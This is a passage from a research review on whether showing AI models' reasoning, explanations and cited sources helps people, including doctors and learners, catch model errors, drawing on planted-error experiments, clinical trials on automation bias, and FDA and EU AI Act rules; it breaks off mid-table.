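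No published experiment appears to have repeated this comparison with the newest models. Wording that matches a model's confidence can only be as informative as that confidence, and results for recent models are mixed. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that the confidence of 11 models exceeded their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a company can't assume that a more capable model's stated confidence will be better calibrated.

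Full traces contain doubts the model wrote while working, and these might also inform readers. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display traces, some participants became more doubtful after seeing repeated self-checks. The questions were easy, and participants judged about nine in ten answers correctly, so the study can't show whether the added doubt was useful.

### Felt and tested understanding

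An explanation can also make people feel that they understand a model without helping them predict what it will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict the model's answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be about all birds and the second about only some. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

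With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth call the accuracy gain modest, but with about 700 predictions in each phase, a two-point difference could easily be chance. The explanations always came second, so some of the added confidence may have come from practice or a second look at the question.

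The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations improved predictions most when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the second question. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues similarly showed that people felt they understood earlier AI systems after reading their explanations but predicted the systems' decisions poorly.

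Studies that measure only felt understanding can therefore overstate how much people understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added model-written text to charts showing what had influenced another AI system's output. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. These ratings don't show whether the text helped people read the charts.

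Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, measured both felt and tested understanding, though of general topics rather than of a model's answers. Their 277 participants spent up to 15 minutes asking Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 about black holes, sleep or the board game Quarto. Average felt understanding rose from about 2.4 to 3.7 out of 5, and participants then answered about 75% of the comprehension questions correctly. The study had no test beforehand and no group without explanations, so it can't show how much of that knowledge came from the model.

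Some participants used a version of the model that was instructed to check their understanding and adapt to it. They rated it as more collaborative, but how well they felt they understood the material and how well they scored on the test were about the same as with the ordinary version. People felt they understood black holes least of all the topics, yet those who studied black holes scored highest on the test. The questions on black holes may have been easier.

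## Experiments with planted errors

People who accept a wrong answer may have read the reasoning carelessly, or the reasoning may have contained no error they could have noticed. These cases are hard to tell apart when the mistakes are the model's own, because they vary from one answer to the next and it is often unclear where they occur. Some researchers therefore insert a known mistake into the reasoning and ask people to find it.

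### How researchers plant an error

Researchers first planted errors to study models. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) added a mistake to one step of a model's reasoning and let the model continue, to see whether its answer depended on the written reasoning. Later studies showed the altered reasoning to people.

Suppose someone asks which of two gyms is cheaper for a year. Gym A charges $40 a month, and Gym B charges $30 a month plus a $150 joining fee. Correct reasoning would be: Gym A costs 12 × $40 = $480, Gym B's monthly charges come to 12 × $30 = $360, and the joining fee raises Gym B's total to $510, so Gym A is cheaper by $30. A researcher then plants an error with one edit. Changing $360 to $330 creates a calculation error, and adding that Gym B refunds the fee after six months creates an invented fact. Stating later that Gym B has no joining fee creates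 a contradiction, and deleting the step that adds the fee creates an omission.

The researcher next checks that the edit created only the intended flaw. Some participants see the edited version and others see the clean one, so the researcher can count both missed errors and *false alarms*, which are reports of an error in clean reasoning.

A high score can be misleading when too few of the examples are correct. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each student ten solutions to school maths problems, nine of them flawed. Students who read the solutions as plain text judged 73.5% correctly, but a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%.

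### Flaws in moral reasoning

For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues recruited 800 US crowd workers. Each saw one picture of a social situation, a short description, and a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The researchers prepared two versions of each of the 400 situations, one with the verdict from the source dataset and one with the opposite verdict.

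To plant the errors, a model picked out the sentences that mattered most to the verdict. Each edit deleted one of these sentences, reversed one so that it contradicted an earlier sentence, or added a plausible detail found in neither the picture nor the description. Two people checked 120 of the edited texts. They confirmed the intended flaw in 95.8% and found an unintended one in 3.3%.

| Reasoning shown | Reported an error, dataset's verdict | Reported an error, opposite verdict | Reported an error, overall | Mean trust (1 to 7) |
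|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invention | 51% | 78% | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People reported about two-thirds of the contradictions and inventions but only two-fifths of the omissions. Sensitivity (*d′*), which accounts for false alarms on clean reasoning, was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for inventions and 0.7 for omissions.

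Participants who saw a verdict opposite to their own reported errors more often, by 23 percentage points for clean reasoning and by 17 to 27 points for flawed reasoning. Disagreement therefore seems to have made people more likely to report an error without making them much better at telling flawed reasoning from clean. Some of the errors they reported in clean reasoning may have been fair objections, because reasoning without any of the three planted flaws can still rest on a moral premise that the reader rejects.

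Trust closely followed agreement with the verdict (correlation 0.82). When the reasoning had no planted error, mean trust was 4.45 with the dataset's verdict and 1.97 with the opposite one, a difference of about 2.5 points. A planted error lowered trust by at most about 1.4 points when the verdict was the dataset's. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge reasoning by its conclusion. But the trust question was about similar judgements in future, and on a moral matter with no answer to look up, someone who finds a verdict wrong has a good reason not to want more like it.

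People who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as people who read reasoning without one (3.12 and 3.23), but those who reported an error gave it a trust rating of 1.99. Noticing the error may not have caused the lower trust, because people who disliked the verdict may have been more likely both to report an error and to distrust the system.

The researchers also varied the wording, using "might" and "perhaps" in some versions and "definitely" and "obvious" in others. People reported errors in 50.4% of texts with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, while trust was 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively. The overall rate for flawed reasoning was about 58%, so these lower percentages appear to include texts without errors. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as some correct reports. It barely changed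 agreement with the verdict, whereas in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a closing statement of certainty made people accept more answers. Moral verdicts may be harder to shift this way than answers to factual questions because people already have their own moral views.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

In the gym example, the reasoning with the omission gives Gym A's cost as $480 and Gym B's monthly charges as $360, and concludes that Gym B is $120 cheaper. A reader with a calculator can confirm both multiplications and the subtraction, yet the recommendation is wrong. To catch the flaw, the reader has to go back to the question and notice that the reasoning never used the joining fee.

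Other omissions are harder to catch because the missing piece isn't in the question either, for example when a derivation uses a formula without checking that it applies.

Some participants may have noticed a gap but reasonably not called it an error, because people often leave obvious premises unstated. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they left out may have seemed too obvious to mention. The 39.4% figure may therefore understate how many people noticed a gap.

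Models also find omissions difficult. Six models that answered the same question as the participants caught between 30% and 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. In a separate test, a model caught 31% of omissions when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, and 79% when the instructions also defined the three error types. It raised false alarms on 20% of clean texts in both cases. When told to look for a missing premise, it caught 90% of omissions but raised false alarms on half of the clean texts. A company that uses a second model to check displayed reasoning can therefore catch many more omissions by describing them in the instructions, though some instructions also increase false alarms. The researchers didn't test whether such instructions would help people.

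Omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six models. The paper reports omissions in 56% to 68% of the texts, but it also reports that only 23% of GPT-5.2's texts contained any error, so the larger figures are probably shares of the flawed texts. Even the 23% may be too high, because the instructions used to label errors also produced false alarms on 20% of clean texts. The finding that omissions were the most common flaw is more believable than the rates, and it matches the *PHYRD* physics test, where most of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors in reproducing known results were omissions.

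### Preferred formats and effective formats

Lim and colleagues tested whether the format of the reasoning affects how well people find mistakes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles in six formats. Plain step-by-step text is what a model writes when told to think step by step. *Plan-and-solve* states a plan and then carries it out, and *least-to-most* breaks the problem into smaller questions. The template format applies a general method for that type of problem. In the majority-vote format, the model solves the problem several times and the display shows how far the solutions agree. The direct format is what the model writes when the prompt asks for an answer but doesn't request reasoning.

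Fifty students at one American university each judged one problem in all six formats. Some versions contained a wrong calculation or a false premise. Students marked the faulty step, said there was no error, or said they couldn't tell.

| Format | Correct step, when students marked one | Correct step, all flawed versions | False alarms | Voted most helpful (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 87.5% | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 11 |
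| Least-to-most | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 73.1% | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 11 |
| Majority vote | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 65.2% | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 57.7% | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 3 |
| Plan-and-solve | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 50.0% | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 13 |
| Template | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 44.4% | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 7 |

The paper's localization scores, in the first column of figures, leave out students who missed the error or couldn't tell where it was. Counting everyone who saw a flawed version lowers all the scores, but plain text still scores highest.

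Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that help them most. Plan-and-solve received the most votes, yet students who used it often marked the wrong step. Students most often named least-to-most as the format that helped them evaluate a solution critically, but it had the highest rate of false alarms.

The evidence for this mismatch is weak. Plan-and-solve received only two more votes than plain text. The false-alarm rates for plain text and least-to-most differ by three responses, which could easily be chance. The difference in finding the faulty step, 21 of 22 with plain text against 12 of 21 with plan-and-solve, is much harder to attribute to chance.

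But the format may not have caused it. Each format had its own text and its own planted error, and only nine problems had errors, so a few awkward errors could have lowered a format's score. In plan-and-solve, for example, a false premise in the plan might reappear when the model carries out the plan, and a student who marked the later step would be counted as wrong. None of the 12 students who found the right step in that format chose the error type the researchers had recorded, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text, so some of the plan-and-solve errors may have been ambiguous. The researchers also planted errors in the factual questions for only two formats, least-to-most and the template, so the formats' overall scores don't all cover the same mix of tasks.

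### Why detection rates differ so much

The 39.4% for omissions is the share of people who said that a flawed text contained an error, whereas the 95.5% for plain step-by-step text is the share who marked the right step among those who marked any step. A closer comparison for the 39.4% is the share of students who either marked a step in a flawed version or said they couldn't tell, which was between 92% and 96% in every format.

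These students had the unusual advantage of seeing the same problem six times, with errors in only some versions, so they could compare the solutions. Someone who had just read a correct solution would quickly notice a different number in the next one. Park and colleagues showed each person a single text, which is closer to what a chatbot's user sees.

The students were also looking for errors that a reader can often check one step at a time. A reader can check a multiplication on its own, a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by comparing a sentence with the picture. To notice an omission, the reader needs some idea of the whole argument. Even with the steps in front of them, the students often disagreed about which one mattered most. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.30 for plain text and 0.11 for the template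 format. People who can't tell which steps an argument depends on are unlikely to notice when one is missing.

Knowledge of the subject also helps. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, gave some learners correct feedback on maths problems and others feedback that was wrong half the time or every time. Learners who had done better on a test beforehand were better at recognising wrong feedback.

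People who are told to look for errors can still miss them. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 power engineering students examined a solution by ChatGPT o1 that contained three genuine mistakes. Eleven students found all three and seven found none. Together they found 50 of a possible 90. One student solved the problem independently, got the same wrong answer as the model, and didn't know how to proceed. Re-solving a problem is a poor check when the reader is likely to make the same mistake as the model.

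The way a task directs students' attention still affects how closely they check a solution. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (2026), many student groups in one condition gave an AI solution high marks because it looked polished, with no clear sign that they had checked the physics. Groups in a critique-focused condition examined the solution more closely. Some groups criticised the solution because of their own misunderstandings, which is how false alarms arise in a real class.

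### Readers who are not hunting for errors

People normally use a chatbot to get an answer, and nobody asks them whether its reasoning contains a mistake. Park and colleagues argue that their quick yes-or-no question is close to ordinary skimming, but the question itself tells people that there may be an error.

Even a warning about possible mistakes can change what people do. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) describes an experiment with 252 pupils in Tokyo who used a tutoring program with a fox character. Some were told that the fox could make mistakes, and the rest were told only to read its messages carefully. The program made no mistakes in either version. Pupils who got the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, but made about as many errors. The hints came from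 the fox, so asking for more of them was not necessarily a way of checking what it said.

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to ordinary use. Participants worked through an introductory statistics lesson with a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to make specific factual errors. The first author's institution, Stevens, reports in *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) that the 177 participants also had an online textbook and a search engine. They could report a problem with a button under every reply and earned a small bonus for doing so. On average, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

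Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, but their scores on the practice problems suggest that many did not notice. They got 25% to 30% of the problems right when the chatbot made errors, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. Some said they checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work for beginners because they know too little to spot a conflict. In a later study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic.

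The 15% isn't directly comparable with the rates for moral reasoning, because the subject, the errors and the readers all differed, but it suggests that people busy with another task catch far fewer errors than people asked to find them. Detection rates from planted-error experiments are therefore better treated as measures of how many errors people can catch when they try than as predictions of how many users will catch.

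Finding a flaw in reasoning is also different from judging an answer, since flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. Neither Park and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues had a comparison group that saw answers without reasoning, so their experiments can't show whether people would have judged the answers more accurately that way.

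## Studies of doctors and other professionals

A radiologist reading a scan knows much more about the subject than most participants in the experiments described so far knew about theirs, and should find it easier to spot errors in a model's argument. But professionals who work with decision aids are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. The review calls it plausible that fluent, assured text worsens the bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

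The review's clearest figures on experience come from a test without any written reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions, but the effect was still large. These gaps overstate how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy below the radiologists' unaided level, because they also include the help radiologists got from right suggestions.

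Training had a stronger effect in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-cancer assessment with 20 radiology residents. Residents at the higher of two training levels had about 90% lower odds of automation bias, though this estimate is very uncertain because the sample was so small. Attitudes to AI seem to matter less than training. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classed as highly sensitive to it, however reliable they thought the AI was.

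### Trials of access to a model

Many trials compare doctors' performance with and without a language model. The best-known early example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only conventional resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources.

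Trials that give physicians access to a chatbot can't show what its explanations contributed, because the physicians see its answers along with any explanations and may also ignore it. The same limit applies to several later trials that Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) review in *AI Consilium*. In a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Physicians with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

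*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested how wrong advice from a language model affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant,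 and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points for the overall score and 18 points for accuracy on the leading diagnosis. These figures cover all six cases, but the flawed recommendations contained errors in only three. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered overall scores on them by about 28 points and accuracy on the leading diagnosis by about 37.

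Both groups saw recommendations from the same model, so the trial shows the effect of wrong advice as a whole. A wrong diagnosis without any argument might have misled the physicians just as much. The trial also had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped. The training may have helped considerably, but wrong advice still misled physicians who had received it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a follow-up trial in which 72 physicians with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived these case ratings from the assessments of three other models.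 The group with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Many of the physicians could apparently do better with the same recommendations when shown which ones to check. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic lights.

### Dermatologists and cited passages

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors use the evidence shown beside an answer. Their system, CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then gives the best passages to a model, the open-weight Llama-4 Scout. For each multiple-choice question, doctors saw the option the model chose and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. CORA did not show an argument linking the passages to the answer, so the study is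 about showing sources rather than reasoning.

The 46 participants were physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Three were residents, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. For each of 16 questions, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage contained enough information to support it, and finally kept or changed their own answer.

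Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Accuracy rose at every level of experience, but some levels had very few physicians. Only two were in their first year after residency. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

This improvement combines the effects of CORA's answer, the passages and a second look at the question, because every physician went through the same steps and nobody saw the answer without the passages. The answer alone could account for most of it. Judging by the published counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so physicians who simply accepted every answer would have done better than these did. The physicians kept their original answer in 31 of the 48 decisions where they had been right and CORA was wrong, but also in 61 of the 171 where they had been wrong and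 CORA was right.

Whether physicians changed their minds depended closely on how they had rated the passages.

| | At least one passage rated as supporting CORA | No passage rated as supporting CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

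When the cited passages seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues say the citations made wrong answers look well grounded. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

The table doesn't show whether the passages changed anyone's mind. Physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, and those the answer had already persuaded might have read the passages more generously. The bottom row is also based on only 48 decisions. A few of the answers marked wrong may have been right, since exam keys contain mistakes, and a passage that really supports the model's answer would be one sign that the key is wrong.

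The physicians' reliance on the passages was still reasonable, because a supporting passage was a useful sign that the answer was right. Among the questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right on 92.9% of those where most of the three saw a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the rest. The sign fails on the small share of questions where the model is wrong and the sources look relevant, which is where a doctor's independent judgement is most valuable.

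### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of displayed reasoning with doctors, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist wrote a diagnosis for 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. The first group worked without a model. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis in a short standard reply, the third saw its ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief comments, and the fourth saw its diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

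| | Short reply | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length (words) | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| Model's accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no model (points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed right diagnoses | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed wrong diagnoses | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether the explanation contained errors. It always did when the step-by-step diagnosis was wrong.

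Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw the short reply (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. That may be true in comparison with the five-diagnosis list, but radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the short reply. They scored higher because they followed correct diagnoses more readily. The full trace had a similar effect in the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues.

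Some of the 7.2 points came from better answers rather than from how they were displayed, because GPT-4 solved 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15. One additional right diagnosis can raise a radiologist's score by up to five points. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this in a regression, and the step-by-step group stayed ahead. They also compared the groups on only the cases where all three displays were equally right or wrong. There, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short reply, and the explanations had no significant effect. The percentages are consistent with a set of just eight cases, and the scores are so high that the model was probably right on all of them. This comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether seeing the reasoning helps radiologists notice the model's errors.

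The short reply also included some reasoning. In the printed example, it names the findings that point to metastatic cancer before giving the diagnosis. The experiment therefore compares a brief justification with one three times as long. Adjusting for the length of the model's text, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took reduced the difference between these two groups to 2.5 points. But this adjustment may also remove some of the explanation's real effect, because a step-by-step explanation is bound to be longer.

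The ranked list, which resembles how doctors are taught to reason, did worst. Radiologists mostly followed its first suggestion even when it was wrong. In three of the seven cases where the first suggestion was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. The model was wrong on different cases in each format, so its errors in those seven cases may also have been harder to overrule.

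Radiologists with less than 12 years' experience and those with more showed broadly the same pattern, but each subgroup had only about a dozen people per display, too few to show whether experience changes the effect of an explanation. Another 42 recruits did not finish the study, which could have made the display groups less comparable if some displays led more people to quit than others.

### Explanations for a fixed diagnosis

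The effect of an explanation is easiest to isolate when the answer stays the same. *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) came close to meeting this condition. Three doctors, with 9, 28 and 40 years' experience, read patients' complaints, each with a diagnosis that a treating doctor had recorded, and said whether the diagnosis was a valid hypothesis. They first judged 500 cases, each with an after-the-fact explanation from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had asked why the complaints matched the diagnosis. They then judged 473 of the same cases again without explanations.

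All three doctors agreed with more diagnoses when they saw an explanation, by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points. The increase was smallest for the doctor with 9 years' experience and largest for the one with 28. Three people are too few to show a trend, but these results don't suggest that long experience protects doctors against a persuasive explanation.

The explanations always came first, so the doctors may have become stricter by the second stage. They may also have remembered some explanations, which would make the measured effect too small. A larger problem is that nobody knows whether the additional agreement was a mistake. The diagnoses were real, and an explanation could have reminded a doctor of a legitimate connection between a symptom and a disease. To measure over-reliance, the researchers would have needed to show doctors wrong diagnoses both with and without explanations.

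Among the 388 recorded diagnoses that all three doctors accepted, at least two doctors found an error in 5% of the explanations, and at least one did in 30%. They seldom flagged the same explanations, and objections that only one doctor raised were often valid. A researcher with medical training then examined 40 explanations that at least two doctors had marked as faulty and found invented symptoms in 24, twice as many as the doctors had mentioned in their comments. Readers can catch an invented symptom without special medical knowledge by comparing the explanation with the complaints, and expertise helps little if they don't make that comparison.

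Doctors may not have time to read a model's reasoning. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a model interviewed patients at a primary care clinic. The researchers chose not to give the doctors its reasoning traces, mainly because they were too long for doctors to review before seeing the patient. They argue that traces would be unlikely to improve diagnosis, because the confidence the model expressed in them was unrelated to whether it was right, but they did not test whether traces helped. A doctor might still use a trace to notice, for example, that the model had overlooked a symptom.

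### Forecasters and energy analysts

Long explanations can also impress people who judge forecasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, 2026) analyzes more than 55,000 forecasts from a multiyear tournament, each with a written rationale. Language models scored the rationales for 60 patterns of reasoning, and these scores predicted which forecasts and forecasters would be accurate. Human ratings of the rationales were less consistently related to accuracy, and the raters gave too much weight to length. They were assessing the quality of the writing and reasoning, so the finding doesn't show that they would have acted on the longer rationales.

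*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of energy forecasts using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as stand-ins for non-expert readers, so all 2,730 judgements came from models rather than people. In one task, the models estimated how far a forecast of a household's electricity use would be from the truth. They chose the right error range 41.7% of the time when they had the forecast and the data behind it, and 39.2% when they also had a written explanation. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, and they appeared to make the models worse at recognising unreliable forecasts. In a further test, Lukassen and colleagues traced higher confidence to the presence of text rather than its content.

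These results are a reason to run the same tests with people, but they can't replace those tests. A model processes every word it receives and doesn't get tired. The two models acting as readers had also written the explanations.

None of these studies involved lawyers or financial advisers, and the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues used lay participants in the role of managers. How well the medical results apply to other professions probably depends on what a professional can check. A lawyer can look up a cited case and check whether it supports the argument, but a financial adviser can verify only the figures used in a forecast, not whether the forecast will prove correct. Advisers may therefore find it harder to reject a coherent argument.

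### What the rules assume about readers

US law on medical software takes into account whether doctors can review the basis for its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines and devices regulator, interprets the exclusion. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, summarises the fourth: the software should enable a clinician to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software. The agency can regulate software that fails this test as a device.

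The FDA issued the current guidance on January 29, 2026, replacing a version from earlier that month. To meet the fourth criterion, according to the National Law Review, software should explain its methods, data sources, validation and limitations in plain language and give patient-specific information. The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that software for time-critical decisions may therefore not meet this criterion. The guidance covers tools for health professionals, not patients.

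The attention to urgency fits the evidence, since a doctor can't review a text without time to read it. But the criterion concerns whether the software enables a doctor to review a recommendation, and a doctor who can do so may still be misled. The dermatologists had the sources, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and were asked whether each source supported the answer. Few clinics would provide as good an opportunity for review. Reviewing the sources worked well when the passages plainly failed to support a wrong answer, but poorly when they seemed to support it.

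The criterion also assumes that the software shows the real basis for its recommendation. If the software shows a guideline and the patient's test results, a doctor can check whether they justify the recommendation, regardless of how the model produced it. But if it shows the model's account of its own reasoning, that account may be unfaithful, and a doctor could review it carefully and still not know why the software made the recommendation.

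The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with over-reliance more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

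Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. Physicians in the Lahore trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output, but flawed recommendations still lowered their scores substantially. The traffic lights in the follow-up trial fit the purpose of Article 14 better, because they marked particular recommendations that needed checking. Their value in practice depends on how often the models behind them are wrong about the same cases as the model they check.

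Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation that used the AI system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is different from showing a model's reasoning to the professional who makes the decision. A bank could accurately explain to a rejected applicant how it used a credit-scoring system without showing any model's reasoning. A fluent justification from a model would not meet the requirement if it misdescribed how the bank had decided.

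## Learning experiments with a test afterwards

Learners need to solve the next problem by themselves, unlike doctors who read a model's reasoning to make the right decision on the case at hand. Experiments that later test learners without the model's help have produced conflicting results on whether a written explanation teaches more than the correct answer alone.

### Four kinds of feedback on a fence problem

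In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) compared four kinds of feedback on equations that describe fences. They recruited American adults online and first asked them for the equation of a fence around three sides of a rectangle. The 470 people who got it right left the study. The final sample was 400 people who had got it wrong, in four groups of about 100.

For each of three practice problems, participants sketched the fence, wrote an equation and received feedback. In one problem, a dog daycare uses 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides *x* and *y*, and one side of length *x* has a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing. The correct equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500. One participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500, leaving out a whole side because of the gate.

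After an answer like this, the answer-only group learned that it was wrong and saw the correct equation. The generic-explanation group also saw a labelled diagram and a prepared explanation of why that equation is correct. The personalised-explanation group saw all of this plus two or three sentences from the model Gemini 3.5 Flash about the learner's own mistake, such as a missing term or a wrong coefficient.

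The fourth group chatted with the same model, which had instructions to ask guiding questions and withhold the answer for its first six replies. It asked the participant above for the perimeter of the yard without a gate, and the participant answered 2*x* + 2*y*. When it asked how the gate changes this, the participant again removed a whole side. It then asked whether the gate takes up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant wrote the correct equation.

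The researchers gave the model the correct equation and the prepared explanation, and an ordinary program checked the learners' equations. The results therefore apply more to tutoring programs that already have the right answer than to a chatbot that has to solve the problem itself.

After a short questionnaire, everyone took a five-question test without help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, such as a fence with two gates. Another had a missing side, like the screening problem, and the last combined several features.

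| | Answer-only | Generic explanation | Personalised explanation | Guided questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder versions of practice problems | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
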